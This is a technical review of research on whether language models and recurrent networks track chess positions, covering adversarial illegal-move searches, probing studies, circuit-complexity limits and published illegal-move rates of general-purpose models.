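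- **Random:** the opponent picks any legal move.
- **Model's own choice:** f(a) = M(a | s), so White plays the legal move that the model itself would expect.

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. One of them, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves 99.86% of the time, but the illegal-move search still got it to make an illegal move in 97.2% of games.

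| Opponent of the 10-million-random-game model | Success in total | Through an illegal move | Through a wrong "game over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move search | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| Random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Board-error search | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% |
| Detours | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% |
| Model's own choice | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |

About half of the 97.2% are games in which the model wrongly predicted that play had ended. That breaks the rules but is not an illegal move in the usual sense. The two kinds of error account for only 26 of the random opponent's 67 percentage points. Some of the remaining games may have ended in text that was not a move.

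Even the 44.5% is far above what chance would produce. Games against the illegal-move search lasted about 51 moves after the opening, and the model made roughly half of them. If its illegal moves had occurred at random at the test-game rate of 0.14%, only about 4% of these games would have contained one. The opponent was steering the model towards positions where it was more likely to make an illegal move.

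### Random and human training games

The two studies' findings on training data seem to conflict. Vafa and colleagues' most consistent Othello model was trained on random games, but in chess, the next-token models trained on large sets of non-random games were harder to force into illegal moves. The illegal-move search succeeded in a little over 38% of games against the Lichess model, compared with 97.2% against the model trained on 10 million random games.

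Vafa and colleagues' test considers every move to which the model gives at least 1% probability, whereas soundness concerns only the model's top choice. Human players favour a few good moves, so the Lichess model's top choice is usually clear and legal. In random chess, about 30 legal moves each get roughly 3%, so an illegal move ranks first if it gets only slightly more. When Balogh and Jelasity compared all moves above 1% with the true set of legal moves, models trained on random games matched it better, which agrees with the Othello result.

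The researchers suspected that the Lichess model seemed sound because the positions were familiar, so they replaced the openings with random legal moves that were not in the training set. The opponents then succeeded much more often.

| Opening | Random opponent | Illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
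| 60 random moves (30 by each side) | 49.5% | 86.4% |

This is good evidence that the Lichess model depends on familiar play, but weaker evidence about the board in particular, because unfamiliar positions can also make the rules harder to apply. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a larger model trained on more than 500 million positions. The model received each position as a FEN string, so it did not have to track the board. Its moves were legal in all 2,000 familiar test positions and puzzles, 96.5% of starting positions with a shuffled back row, and 90.2% of artificial positions with up to 15 white knights. The errors must come from misreading the FEN or misapplying the rules, and a model given only moves could have the same trouble after a random opening.

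The meaning of "game over" also differs between the training sets. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns, so predicting the end of an unfinished game can be a reasonable guess about human behaviour. When White played the Lichess model's own preferred moves, 21.2% of games ended in a wrong "game over" and 3.0% in an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity give this breakdown only for the familiar openings, so it is unclear how much of the 86.4% came from illegal moves.

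The amount of data matters at least as much as the kind. With 500,000 games each, the random and human next-token models had almost the same rate of legal moves on their own test games, 96.3% and 96.4%. The championship version of Othello-GPT was trained on far fewer games than the synthetic version, so its failures may be due in large part to the small training set. The Othello comparison cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the kind.

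### Past the longest training game

No training game in the chess study was longer than 150 moves, counting both sides, and many of the models became extremely unreliable once a game passed that length. The clearest case is the Lichess model that learned to give all legal moves equal probability. It scored highest for legality on test games, at 99.98%, yet lost 91.4% of its games against a random opponent. Those games lasted 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening, so the model typically failed close to the 150-move limit.

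Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board independent of game length. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. Their models follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in a sequence. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game were never trained, so they carry no useful information. A network could have an excellent method for tracking the board and still fail when it cannot tell where a move belongs in the sequence.

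Balogh and Jelasity found support for this explanation when they repeated the experiment with 24 models of the LLaMA design, which encodes places in the sequence by rotating vectors through an angle that grows steadily along it. Some of these models could play legal moves beyond move 150, especially those trained to predict all the legal options. They still did worse past that limit, so the encoding of places probably explains only part of the problem.

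### Does the probed board drive the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the boards found by probes "have no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models". This conflicts with the earlier experiments, in which editing a network's board changed its moves to match.

Part of their case rests on the board-error search. It did make the probe's readings worse, but it beat the Lichess model in only about 6% of games, fewer than the random opponent did. Making the probed board wrong was thus a poor way to cause an illegal move. And when the models trained on large datasets did make one, it was usually illegal on the probed board too. (The text of the study describes these figures the other way round in one place, but only the version in the table's caption fits the conclusion.)

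The researchers also compared two gradients at the last layer, one for the error in the probed board and one for the error in the next-token prediction. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that error fastest. The gradients' average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, so they were almost at right angles.

The near-right angle between the two gradients is less informative than it sounds. In a random game, the error in the next-token prediction depends on which of the 30 or so legal moves came next, which can't be predicted from the board. The two gradients could therefore be unrelated even in a network that used its board perfectly to work out the legal moves, and in a space of 768 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle.

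Probing the last layer is a more basic problem because the board may still be readable there after the network has finished using it, as with the late edits to Othello models. After that layer, the model only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible token, which is not enough to determine whether a bishop, a king and the empty squares between them form a pin.

The choice of layer also mattered in other experiments. Karvonen's edits to a chess network worked much better in a middle layer than in the last. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues read the position best at layer 18 of 48 but edited it best at layer 11. Middle layers don't always work best, though. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) copied activations between pairs of boards with different best moves. Copying at layer 25 of 28 switched the model's answer to the other board's best move in 66 of 100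 pairs, while copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The activations at layer 25 may have contained the chosen move as well as the board, so this result does not establish where the model uses the position.

The probes' inaccuracy is a further weakness. The probe for the Lichess next-token model got 97.0% of squares right, or about two wrong per position, a far higher error rate than that of Karvonen's probes. An opponent that exploits a less accurate probe may be finding the probe's mistakes instead of the network's.

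The jointly trained probes avoid this problem, classifying nearly 100% of squares correctly in the models trained on the largest datasets. Yet the illegal-move search succeeded in 97.6% of games against the next-token model trained jointly with a probe on 10 million random games. A correct board in the activations is therefore not enough to ensure legal play. But the extra training only required the board to be present in the last layer, where little computation remains that could use it.

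Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the network's board, so their results don't rule out that it has a causal role. Their results are compatible with the earlier interventions if a network uses its board in most positions but applies the rules with gaps that an opponent can find. To test this directly, researchers could combine the two methods: stop the game just before a forced illegal move, strengthen the correct board in the middle layers, and see whether the network then plays a legal move. A similar repair prevented many of the taxi model's illegal turns.

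### How strict a standard soundness is

All 24 chess models are unsound, though showing this hardly required an opponent. A single illegal move in an ordinary test game is enough to make a model unsound, a standard few human players would meet. Even the best model made about two illegal moves in every 10,000. When the next-token model trained on 10 million random games played both sides, 26% of its games ended in an error.

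A worst-case search is useful because it shows how easily an opponent can find errors, and where. It has advantages over a larger set of test games, which would mostly add positions of the kind the model handles well. The weaknesses it finds also seem to be more than isolated slips. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move search still succeeded in 95.8% of games when the model sampled from its four most probable tokens at each step instead of always taking the top one.

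The 97% figure is misleading as an estimate of everyday reliability, though, because the opponent can see the probability of every illegal reply before it moves, which no normal opponent can do. The success rate of random play is a better guide to what happens when games are merely unusual.

Soundness is also a poor definition of having a consistent board. A program that kept a perfect board but made one typing error in a million moves would be unsound. A model could also be sound while treating two routes to the same position quite differently, if it relied on an enormous set of unrelated shortcuts that happened to cover every case.

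Combining the two studies' methods would test consistency more directly. After an opponent forces the model into an illegal move, researchers could reach the same position through a different order of moves and ask the model for a move again. If it repeats the illegal move, the fault probably lies in how it handles that position. If it plays a legal move instead, its answer depends on the order of moves, and it was not working from one consistent board.

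## The effect of architecture, size and training data on state tracking

Most of the networks in the Othello and chess experiments were transformers, which rebuild much of the position from the move list at every turn. A recurrent network instead stores a state and updates it after each move. In theory, some recurrent networks can therefore track things that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot. Tests on chess partly support the theory, although the difference between the two kinds of network shrinks as they grow and almost vanishes on human games.

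### A fixed number of steps for any history

In a recurrent network, the stored state after a move depends on the previous state and the move itself:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, mₜ)

After 100 moves, a recurrent network has applied its update function 100 times in a row, so the number of successive steps grows with the length of the game. A transformer processes all the moves in parallel. Within a layer, information can pass from any earlier move to the latest one, but only the next layer can build on the result. A six-layer transformer therefore has six successive steps, whether the game has lasted ten moves or 300.

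A network can track some kinds of state in a few steps. The state of a light switch, for example, depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even, so the network can count the presses in any order. Order matters when someone swaps balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and asks where ball 5 is. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) used this kind of problem to study the limits of different network designs.

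The argument compares two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, using gates that count how many of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. In NC¹, the gates are simpler, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the length. Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the objects through sequences of every length.

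### Chess moves that work as swaps

Merrill and colleagues extended the result to chess by constructing a position in which sequences of legal moves swap pieces. Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. With Black to move, these twelve half-moves (single moves by one player) exchange the pieces on a8 and c8:

```
a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1
c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1
```

The piece from a8 moves through a7 and c7 to c8, while the piece from c8 moves through c6 and a6 to a8. White only shuffles a piece between a1 and b1. Rooks and queens can both move along rows and columns, so the record looks the same whichever of the two pieces is the rook. Similar sequences swap other pairs, and a series of swaps can produce any arrangement of the five pieces. A network that can always determine whether the rook is back on a8 can therefore solve the five-object problem.

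The proof by Merrill and colleagues depends on notation that gives only the source and target squares of each move. In PGN, a rook move begins with R, so in this position the last such move would give the rook's location, however many swaps came before it. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier.

### An assumption that is still unproved

The proof of the limit on transformers assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. This means that circuits whose depth grows slowly with input length can solve some problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot. If the assumption is false, the proof no longer rules out a fixed-depth transformer that tracks chess perfectly, but such a transformer still might not exist.

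The question was still open in November 2026, when *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a paper on mathematical logic, listed it as unsolved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) bases a result about transformers on the gap between constant-depth and logarithmic-depth circuits, and describes that gap as widely believed but unproven.

AI systems settled several other famous questions in complexity theory in 2026, including VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. But that proof doesn't appear to help separate TC⁰ from NC¹. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include these two.

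Broad agreement among experts is also weaker support than it used to be. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture on which researchers had based many results. This is a reason to state the theorem's condition whenever citing it, although it is not direct evidence about TC⁰ and NC¹.

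### Short games and written-out reasoning

Even if the assumption is true, the theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length. A transformer with enough layers could still track every game of up to 300 moves and fail on longer ones. Each swap in the proof takes twelve half-moves, so a typical human game of about 69 half-moves has room for only five swaps. The proof also ignores draws by repetition, which could end a real game that kept returning to the same positions.

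The depth a network needs may also grow slowly with the length of the game, because the network can combine neighbouring moves into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven rounds cover 128 half-moves and nine cover 512. When tracking the order of five objects, each combined update is one of only 120 rearrangements, so it is easy to store. A combined update for a whole chessboard is far more complicated, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

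Written-out reasoning also weakens the limit. Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and the model runs all its layers again. If it writes down the position after every move, the text serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's stored state, and the number of successive steps grows with the length of the game. The theorem limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a reasoning model that can write as much as it needs. Such a model can still make mistakes in the text, and if it puts a piece on the wrong square, the error may carry over into later positions.

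### Recurrence alone is not enough

A network can update a state at every step and still have the transformer's limitation. State-space models, a family of fast recurrent networks that includes S4 and Mamba, use updates of the form

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

where xₜ is the input and Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. In S4, A is the same at every step. In Mamba, it depends on the input but is diagonal, so each number in the state gets its own multiplier and cannot change places with another. Products of diagonal matrices also come out the same in any order, while the result of a series of swaps depends on the order.

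Merrill and colleagues proved that both designs, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰. They also showed that a single recurrent layer can solve the five-object problem if A can be any matrix and depends on the input. A different matrix can then represent each swap, and multiplying the matrices carries out the swaps in order.

To test this, they trained networks on three tasks. In each, the network read a series of operations from a set of 60 and had to give their combined result after every step. The first task was addition modulo 60, where the order of the operations makes no difference. Order matters in the other two. The second task used 60 rearrangements of five objects and is as hard as the full swapping problem, but circuits in TC⁰ can solve the third.

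An ordinary recurrent network and the version with unrestricted matrices needed only one layer for all three tasks, regardless of sequence length. In both tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew longer, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two. The theory predicts this for the rearrangements, but not for the task within TC⁰. For that task, the experiment can't show whether these designs are unable to express the solution with a fixed number of layers or whether training failed to find it.

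### Testing four designs on ten million chess games

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* tests whether such differences matter in a real game. Walker and Lyons trained networks on ten million human games from Lichess, with about 680 million positions. After every half-move, a network had to give 75 labels: the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, four castling rights, two labels for the en passant square, and four for the counters that record the move number and progress towards a fifty-move draw. A position counts as exactly right only if all 75 labels are correct.

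The study compared a transformer with three recurrent designs. SLiCE uses matrices made of 8×8 blocks, so numbers within a block can mix. Gated DeltaNet can reverse the sign of part of its state, which is useful for tracking facts that switch back and forth. Mamba-3, a successor to Mamba, has more flexible updates. Each design came in four sizes, with one, two, four or six layers and from about 3 million to 43 million parameters.

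The networks faced three sets of 10,000 games:

- **Human games** come from a later month on Lichess and average 69 half-moves.
- **Random games** consist of random legal moves played until the game ends. They average 328 half-moves.
- **Length-matched random games** are the same random games, cut off to match the lengths of the human ones.

The length-matched set matters because the full random games are both stranger and much longer than the training games. The table shows the percentage of positions with all 75 labels correct.

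| Test games | Design | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Transformer | 26.69 | 74.44 | 99.86 | 99.96 |
| Human | SLiCE | 41.23 | 96.57 | 99.85 | 99.95 |
| Human | Mamba-3 | 51.97 | 98.13 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| Human | Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 | 99.12 | 99.93 | 99.96 |
| Random, matched length | Transformer | 12.38 | 39.10 | 92.51 | 97.38 |
| Random, matched length | SLiCE | 19.44 | 74.65 | 94.40 | 96.60 |
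| Random, matched length | Mamba-3 | 26.47 | 81.62 | 97.52 | 99.03 |
| Random, matched length | Gated DeltaNet | 23.68 | 88.43 | 98.06 | 98.71 |
| Random, full length | Transformer | 2.63 | 8.58 | 59.45 | 72.93 |
| Random, full length | SLiCE | 4.14 | 33.16 | 70.85 | 73.46 |
| Random, full length | Mamba-3 | 5.66 | 33.31 | 68.78 | 81.13 |
| Random, full length | Gated DeltaNet | 5.05 | 36.15 | 56.88 | 61.19 |

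On human games, the transformer is far behind the other designs with one or two layers. With four or more layers, all the designs score at least 99.85%, so their results barely differ. The difference is larger on the length-matched random games, where the six-layer transformer gets 2.62% of positions wrong and the six-layer Mamba-3 gets 0.97% wrong.

The six-layer transformer also does better than SLiCE on the length-matched games, so recurrent designs aren't always better. This result fits the theory only loosely, since the theory doesn't predict which design should do better at games of this length. The larger networks are wider as well as deeper, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the transformer's improvement came from the extra layers.

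Memorized positions do not explain the high scores on human games. About 17% of the opening sequences in the human test games (counting every stage of each game as a separate sequence) also appear in the training games. When Walker and Lyons left those out, the six-layer networks still got 99.93% to 99.98% of positions exactly right. Unfamiliar move codes do not explain the lower scores on random games, because every code in those games also occurs in the training games.

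A transformer could still take shortcuts that work better on human games. Suppose the record contains a1d1 and, much later, d1d7. To identify the piece on d7, the network could trace it back to d1 and then to a1, where a rook starts. In human games, it may be able to infer the piece from typical play without tracing every step. Typical play is no guide in random games, where each piece also moves about ten times on average over 328 half-moves, compared with about two in a human game.

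### Restricting how the state can change

Walker and Lyons also trained a more restricted version of each recurrent design. They limited SLiCE to diagonal matrices, replaced Mamba-3 with the older Mamba-2, and prevented Gated DeltaNet from reversing signs. The table shows how many percentage points the full version gained over the restricted one on length-matched random games.

| Design | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
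|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiCE | +9.62 | +22.18 | +7.51 | +5.34 |
| Mamba | +3.37 | +13.20 | +3.33 | +3.23 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +1.15 | +8.05 | +2.00 | −0.15 |

The gains for SLiCE and Mamba support the theoretical argument that the type of update matters. But on human games, all the restricted networks with six layers scored above 99.3%, so the restrictions had little visible effect. On length-matched random games, six-layer diagonal SLiCE got 91.26% of positions right and Mamba-2 got 95.80%, both below the transformer. Recurrence alone therefore did not guarantee better tracking, although both restricted designs beat the transformer with two layers.

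The comparison is clearest for Gated DeltaNet, the only architecture whose two versions have the same number of parameters. It is also the one where the advantage disappears at the largest size. Extra parameters alone cannot explain the gain for SLiCE, since the full version with 18.6 million parameters did better than the diagonal version with 27.2 million. However, the versions of SLiCE and Mamba also differ in other ways. The reported uncertainty covers only the choice of test games, so retraining the networks from different random starting weights might change the smaller differences.

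### How accuracy changes over a long game

In full-length random games, accuracy falls steeply as the game goes on, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct positions for the six-layer networks at different stages, counted in half-moves.

| Stage of the game | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
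| 80–100 | 89.75 | 86.50 | 96.01 | 95.07 |
| 160–180 | 79.95 | 80.17 | 88.99 | 86.80 |
| 240–260 | 72.82 | 82.01 | 88.26 | 13.23 |
| 320–340 | 37.61 | 34.53 | 46.44 | 1.25 |
| 400–420 | 0.04 | 14.34 | 20.74 | 0.00 |
| 500–520 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At half-moves 500 to 520, the networks still track most of the position, although they never get all of it exactly right. They get between 93.5% and 97.2% of individual labels right. Mamba-3 averages about two wrong labels out of 75.

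Some of the decline comes from the counters. When Gated DeltaNet drops to 13.23%, it averages only about one wrong label per position, which would fit a network that often gets the board right but the move number wrong. Few human games last long enough to train a network on such high move numbers. Near half-move 510, the move number reaches 256 and no longer fits in one byte, so a label that is zero in every shorter game has to change.

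The counters hardly affect which moves are legal, so for this purpose it is better to leave them out. Walker and Lyons report separate scores for the six-layer networks over whole random games, again in percent:

| Correct labels | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 squares | 81.25 | 84.97 | 92.08 | 87.44 |
| Side to move, castling and en passant | 97.53 | 98.34 | 99.26 | 99.93 |
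| Everything except the counters | 81.10 | 84.64 | 92.01 | 87.43 |
| Counters | 84.85 | 84.77 | 86.99 | 65.92 |
| All 75 labels | 72.93 | 73.46 | 81.13 | 61.19 |

Gated DeltaNet ranks last when all 75 labels count, but second when the counters are excluded, and the transformer then falls to last place. All three recurrent designs therefore still track the facts that determine legal moves better than the transformer does in long, unfamiliar games. The breakdown by stage combines all 75 labels, so it doesn't show when each design begins to lose track of the pieces.

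### What size and training improve

Scale clearly improves tracking on unfamiliar games too. Between one layer and six, the transformer's error rate on length-matched random games fell from 87.6% of positions to 2.6%. This would be hard to explain if larger networks had only learned more about typical human play. But the improvement is incomplete, as the share of games in which the transformer got every position right makes clear:

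| Test games | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.02% | 11.91% | 97.35% | 99.61% |
| Random, matched length | 0.00% | 1.79% | 53.81% | 76.62% |
| Random, full length | 0.00% | 0.06% | 1.79% | 4.87% |

The largest transformer made a mistake in about one human game in 250, but in nearly one in four random games of the same length. Increasing the number of layers from four to six cut the share of games with a mistake almost sevenfold for human games, but only by half for random games of the same length. Even Mamba-3, the best design, tracked only 10.83% of the full-length random games without a mistake.

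Networks trained to predict moves also improve with size. Karvonen's 16-layer chess network made illegal moves half as often as the 8-layer one. Those rates come from play similar to the training games, though, so either network could make illegal moves more often in strange positions.

More training helped the four-layer transformer much more than the two-layer one. Walker and Lyons first trained each network for one pass through the data, then retrained the best configurations for four passes with a different learning-rate schedule. On validation games, the four-layer transformer's error rate fell from 1.85% to about 0.12%. The two-layer transformer's error rate fell only from 32.9% to 25.0%, so repeating the same games did little to make up for its small size.

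These experiments did not vary the number of training games or train on random ones. Other chess experiments suggest that the number of games strongly affects how well a model finds a legal square for a given piece and avoids illegal moves against a hostile opponent. It is still unclear how much of the remaining gap on random games comes from the networks' design and how much from their training only on human games.

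### Learning the state directly

During training, the networks in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* receive the correct position after every half-move, while a language model trained on game records receives only the next move. The language model might learn to ignore a lost castling right if the loss rarely changes what people play, but Walker and Lyons's networks lose accuracy every time they get castling rights wrong. The networks' scores show what each design can learn when training rewards state tracking directly, not how well a language model of the same size would track a game.

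The networks also never choose a move, so the benchmark has no illegal-move rate. A network can encode the position correctly and still make illegal moves, as did the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained together with a board probe.

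## Illegal-move rates of general-purpose language models

Published illegal-move rates for general-purpose models range from almost zero to over 80%, and much of this range comes from differences between the tests. Most tests show the model the current position, so illegal moves are only weak evidence about how well it tracks hidden state.

### Puzzles and game records in 2023 and 2024

In March 2024, the head of the search company Kagi published an early comparison, *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve*. Each model received the puzzles as FEN positions and had to find the best move.

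| Model | Illegal answers | Puzzles solved | Solved, as a share of legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-turbo-preview | 16.3% | 22.9% | 27% |
| gpt-4 | 18.3% | 19.5% | 24% |
| claude-3-opus | 46.4% | 7.2% | 13% |
| claude-3-haiku | 59.0% | 3.8% | 9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.3% | 2.3% | 7% |
| mistral-large | 81.3% | 0.4% | 2% |

Illegal answers explain only part of the gap in puzzle scores, since the weaker models also solved fewer puzzles when their answers were legal. Larger models did not always give fewer illegal answers than smaller ones from the same family. Claude 3 Sonnet gave illegal answers to 66.3% of the puzzles, more than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Puzzles probably produce more illegal moves than ordinary games, because they often involve checks and pins.

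Unlike its close relative gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct became known for making unusually few illegal moves when given the PGN record of a game. It continues a text instead of answering in a chat, so testers could give it the moves so far and let it write the next one, without ever showing it the board. *LLM CHESS* cautions that early reports of surprising chess skill often relied on a few models, PGN completions or idealized prompts.

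The contrast between the two models is surprising, because a FEN removes the need to track the position. One possible reason is that the web contains huge numbers of game records, in which a legal move nearly always comes next, but far fewer FEN positions followed by a move. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the notation from that of turning a model into a chatbot.

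### Failing with the legal moves on request

In the standard version of *LLM CHESS*, from December 2025, models have commands to display the board, list the legal moves and make a move, so they do not have to work out the legal moves themselves. Every turn begins a new conversation that leaves out the earlier moves. A model loses the game if it fails three times at the same step or uses ten steps without moving. Each model played 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random.

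| Model | Ended by the model's failure | Drawn | Lost to checkmate | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Average of 29 other models | 71.9% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| o3 (medium effort) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.0% | 90.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

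The first column gives the share of games that a model lost by failing to make an acceptable move, not its illegal-move rate. A model could also fail without attempting an illegal move, for example by repeatedly giving an invalid command.

The averages also leave out 35 models that lost every game through such failures. These failures ended an average of 56% of games across the 44 included models, and 75% across all 79.

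Reasoning models did much better on average than non-reasoning models, but the two groups overlap. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, completed all 30 of its games without a fatal failure. Its games averaged about 195 half-moves, so it completed roughly 2,900 turns. It was allowed retries, so it may still have attempted illegal moves. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed in 60% of its games.

An experiment with pairs of models suggests that many failures occurred because models found usable moves but didn't submit them properly. Reasoning models that often broke the protocol, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed replies, and GPT-4.1-mini combined the proposals into the final command. GPT-4.1-mini plays chess poorly and made a serious blunder on 31% of its own moves. Yet no game played this way ended early because of a failure, and the win rate was well above what the reasoning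 models achieved alone.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games and found that none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. Some models even lost to a player that chose moves at random. Such losses may reflect illegal moves and mistyped commands rather than a total lack of chess ability. In *LLM CHESS*, the random player rarely checkmated anyone and won mainly because it never made either kind of error.

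### Changing what the model sees

The researchers also repeated the test on two reasoning models at low effort, with different information and commands. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, only one command | 71.7 | 96.7 |
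| Standard, with the board as a FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN, without the list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Standard, with the earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |

Putting the board and legal moves in the prompt raised o4-mini's score by 23 points. The model could already request this information, so the improvement must come either from easier handling of the commands or from having information it would not otherwise have requested.

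When the board was given as a FEN both times, removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score by 8 points and Grok 3 Mini's by 27. o4-mini's drop is two and a half games out of 30, which could be chance. Grok 3 Mini seems to have relied on the list much more. The main text of *LLM CHESS* concludes that o4-mini improved without the list, but it compares the FEN version without the list to the standard version, which draws the board with chess symbols. Those symbols do not show castling or en passant rights, while a FEN does.

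After an illegal move, the error message also gave the model the full FEN, whichever version of the board the test was using. A legal retry could therefore reflect a better view of the position as well as the warning about the first move.

### Forfeits and retries in Kaggle's contests

Eight models competed in Kaggle's first chess tournament for language models, a knockout held in August 2025. A model that failed to find a legal move in four attempts lost the game. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reports that Kimi k2 lost all four of its games to o3 this way, none lasting more than eight moves. Checkmates outnumbered forfeits in only one of the four first-round matches.

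For a model to have even an even chance of forfeiting within eight turns, about 54% of its attempts would have to be illegal, if the attempts were independent:

1 − (1 − 0.54⁴)⁸ ≈ 0.5

Losing all four games this way suggests either an even higher rate or a tendency to repeat related mistakes. Kimi k2 played good moves while it followed known openings, so its errors must have been concentrated in the few turns after that.

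The explanations that Kimi k2 wrote with its moves suggest two different causes of illegal moves. Pinhata describes games in which the model gave the correct position of every piece but got the rules of movement wrong, and another game in which it misplaced several pieces. Counting only forfeits would hide this difference. Written explanations don't reliably show how a model chose its move, but a wrong list of pieces is still a visible error.

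A much larger contest followed. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, report on 11 models available in February 2026, with 40 games between each pair. On every turn, the harness showed the FEN and the full list of moves but no list of legal ones. After a failed attempt, it told the model only that the move was invalid. The researchers count the retries per game:

- The best-performing Gemini 3 model needed fewer than 0.2 on average against every opponent.
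- GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one.
- Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and o3 needed roughly 0.5 to 1.7 in some pairings.
- DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten.

In a game with 40 turns per player, 0.2 retries would mean that about 0.5% of attempts failed, and ten retries would mean 20%. These conversions are rough because game lengths varied. The count also includes badly formatted moves, although the harness accepted small slips such as a missing check symbol.

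The number of retries a model needed also depended on how strong its opponent was. A strong opponent probably creates more threats, which leave fewer legal moves. One common error was a move that left the king in check, which Toshniwal and colleagues' small chess model also made.

In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. The models were given the current position throughout, so forgetting earlier moves is a poor explanation for the late errors. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorized openings help early on and that later positions are more complex. Starting the games from 20 different popular openings did not change the pattern, but a model is likely to have memorized popular openings.

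### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested the effect of familiarity more directly in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They gave each model 1,500 positions as FEN strings and allowed one answer per position. A third of the positions were openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came after each side had made ten random moves. For the rest, a program put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The table gives the share of illegal answers with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

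| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without cut-off replies | 2.2% | 16.8% | 54.3% |

The last row matters because the test limited Claude's replies to 1,024 tokens, enough for the short answer requested. In 200 of the 500 positions with randomly placed pieces, Claude reasoned in ordinary text and reached the limit, usually before giving a legal move. The test counted these replies as illegal. Without them, Claude's illegal-move rate is close to Gemini's, although the remaining positions may be easier than those where Claude reasoned at length.

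Pleiss and colleagues consider the rise in illegal moves their most robust evidence that the models generalize poorly. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should not break them more often in an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason not to treat the 0.2% rate as proof that Gemini reliably applies the rules. In a common opening, a model can repeat a popular reply, which will be legal even if the model never checks.

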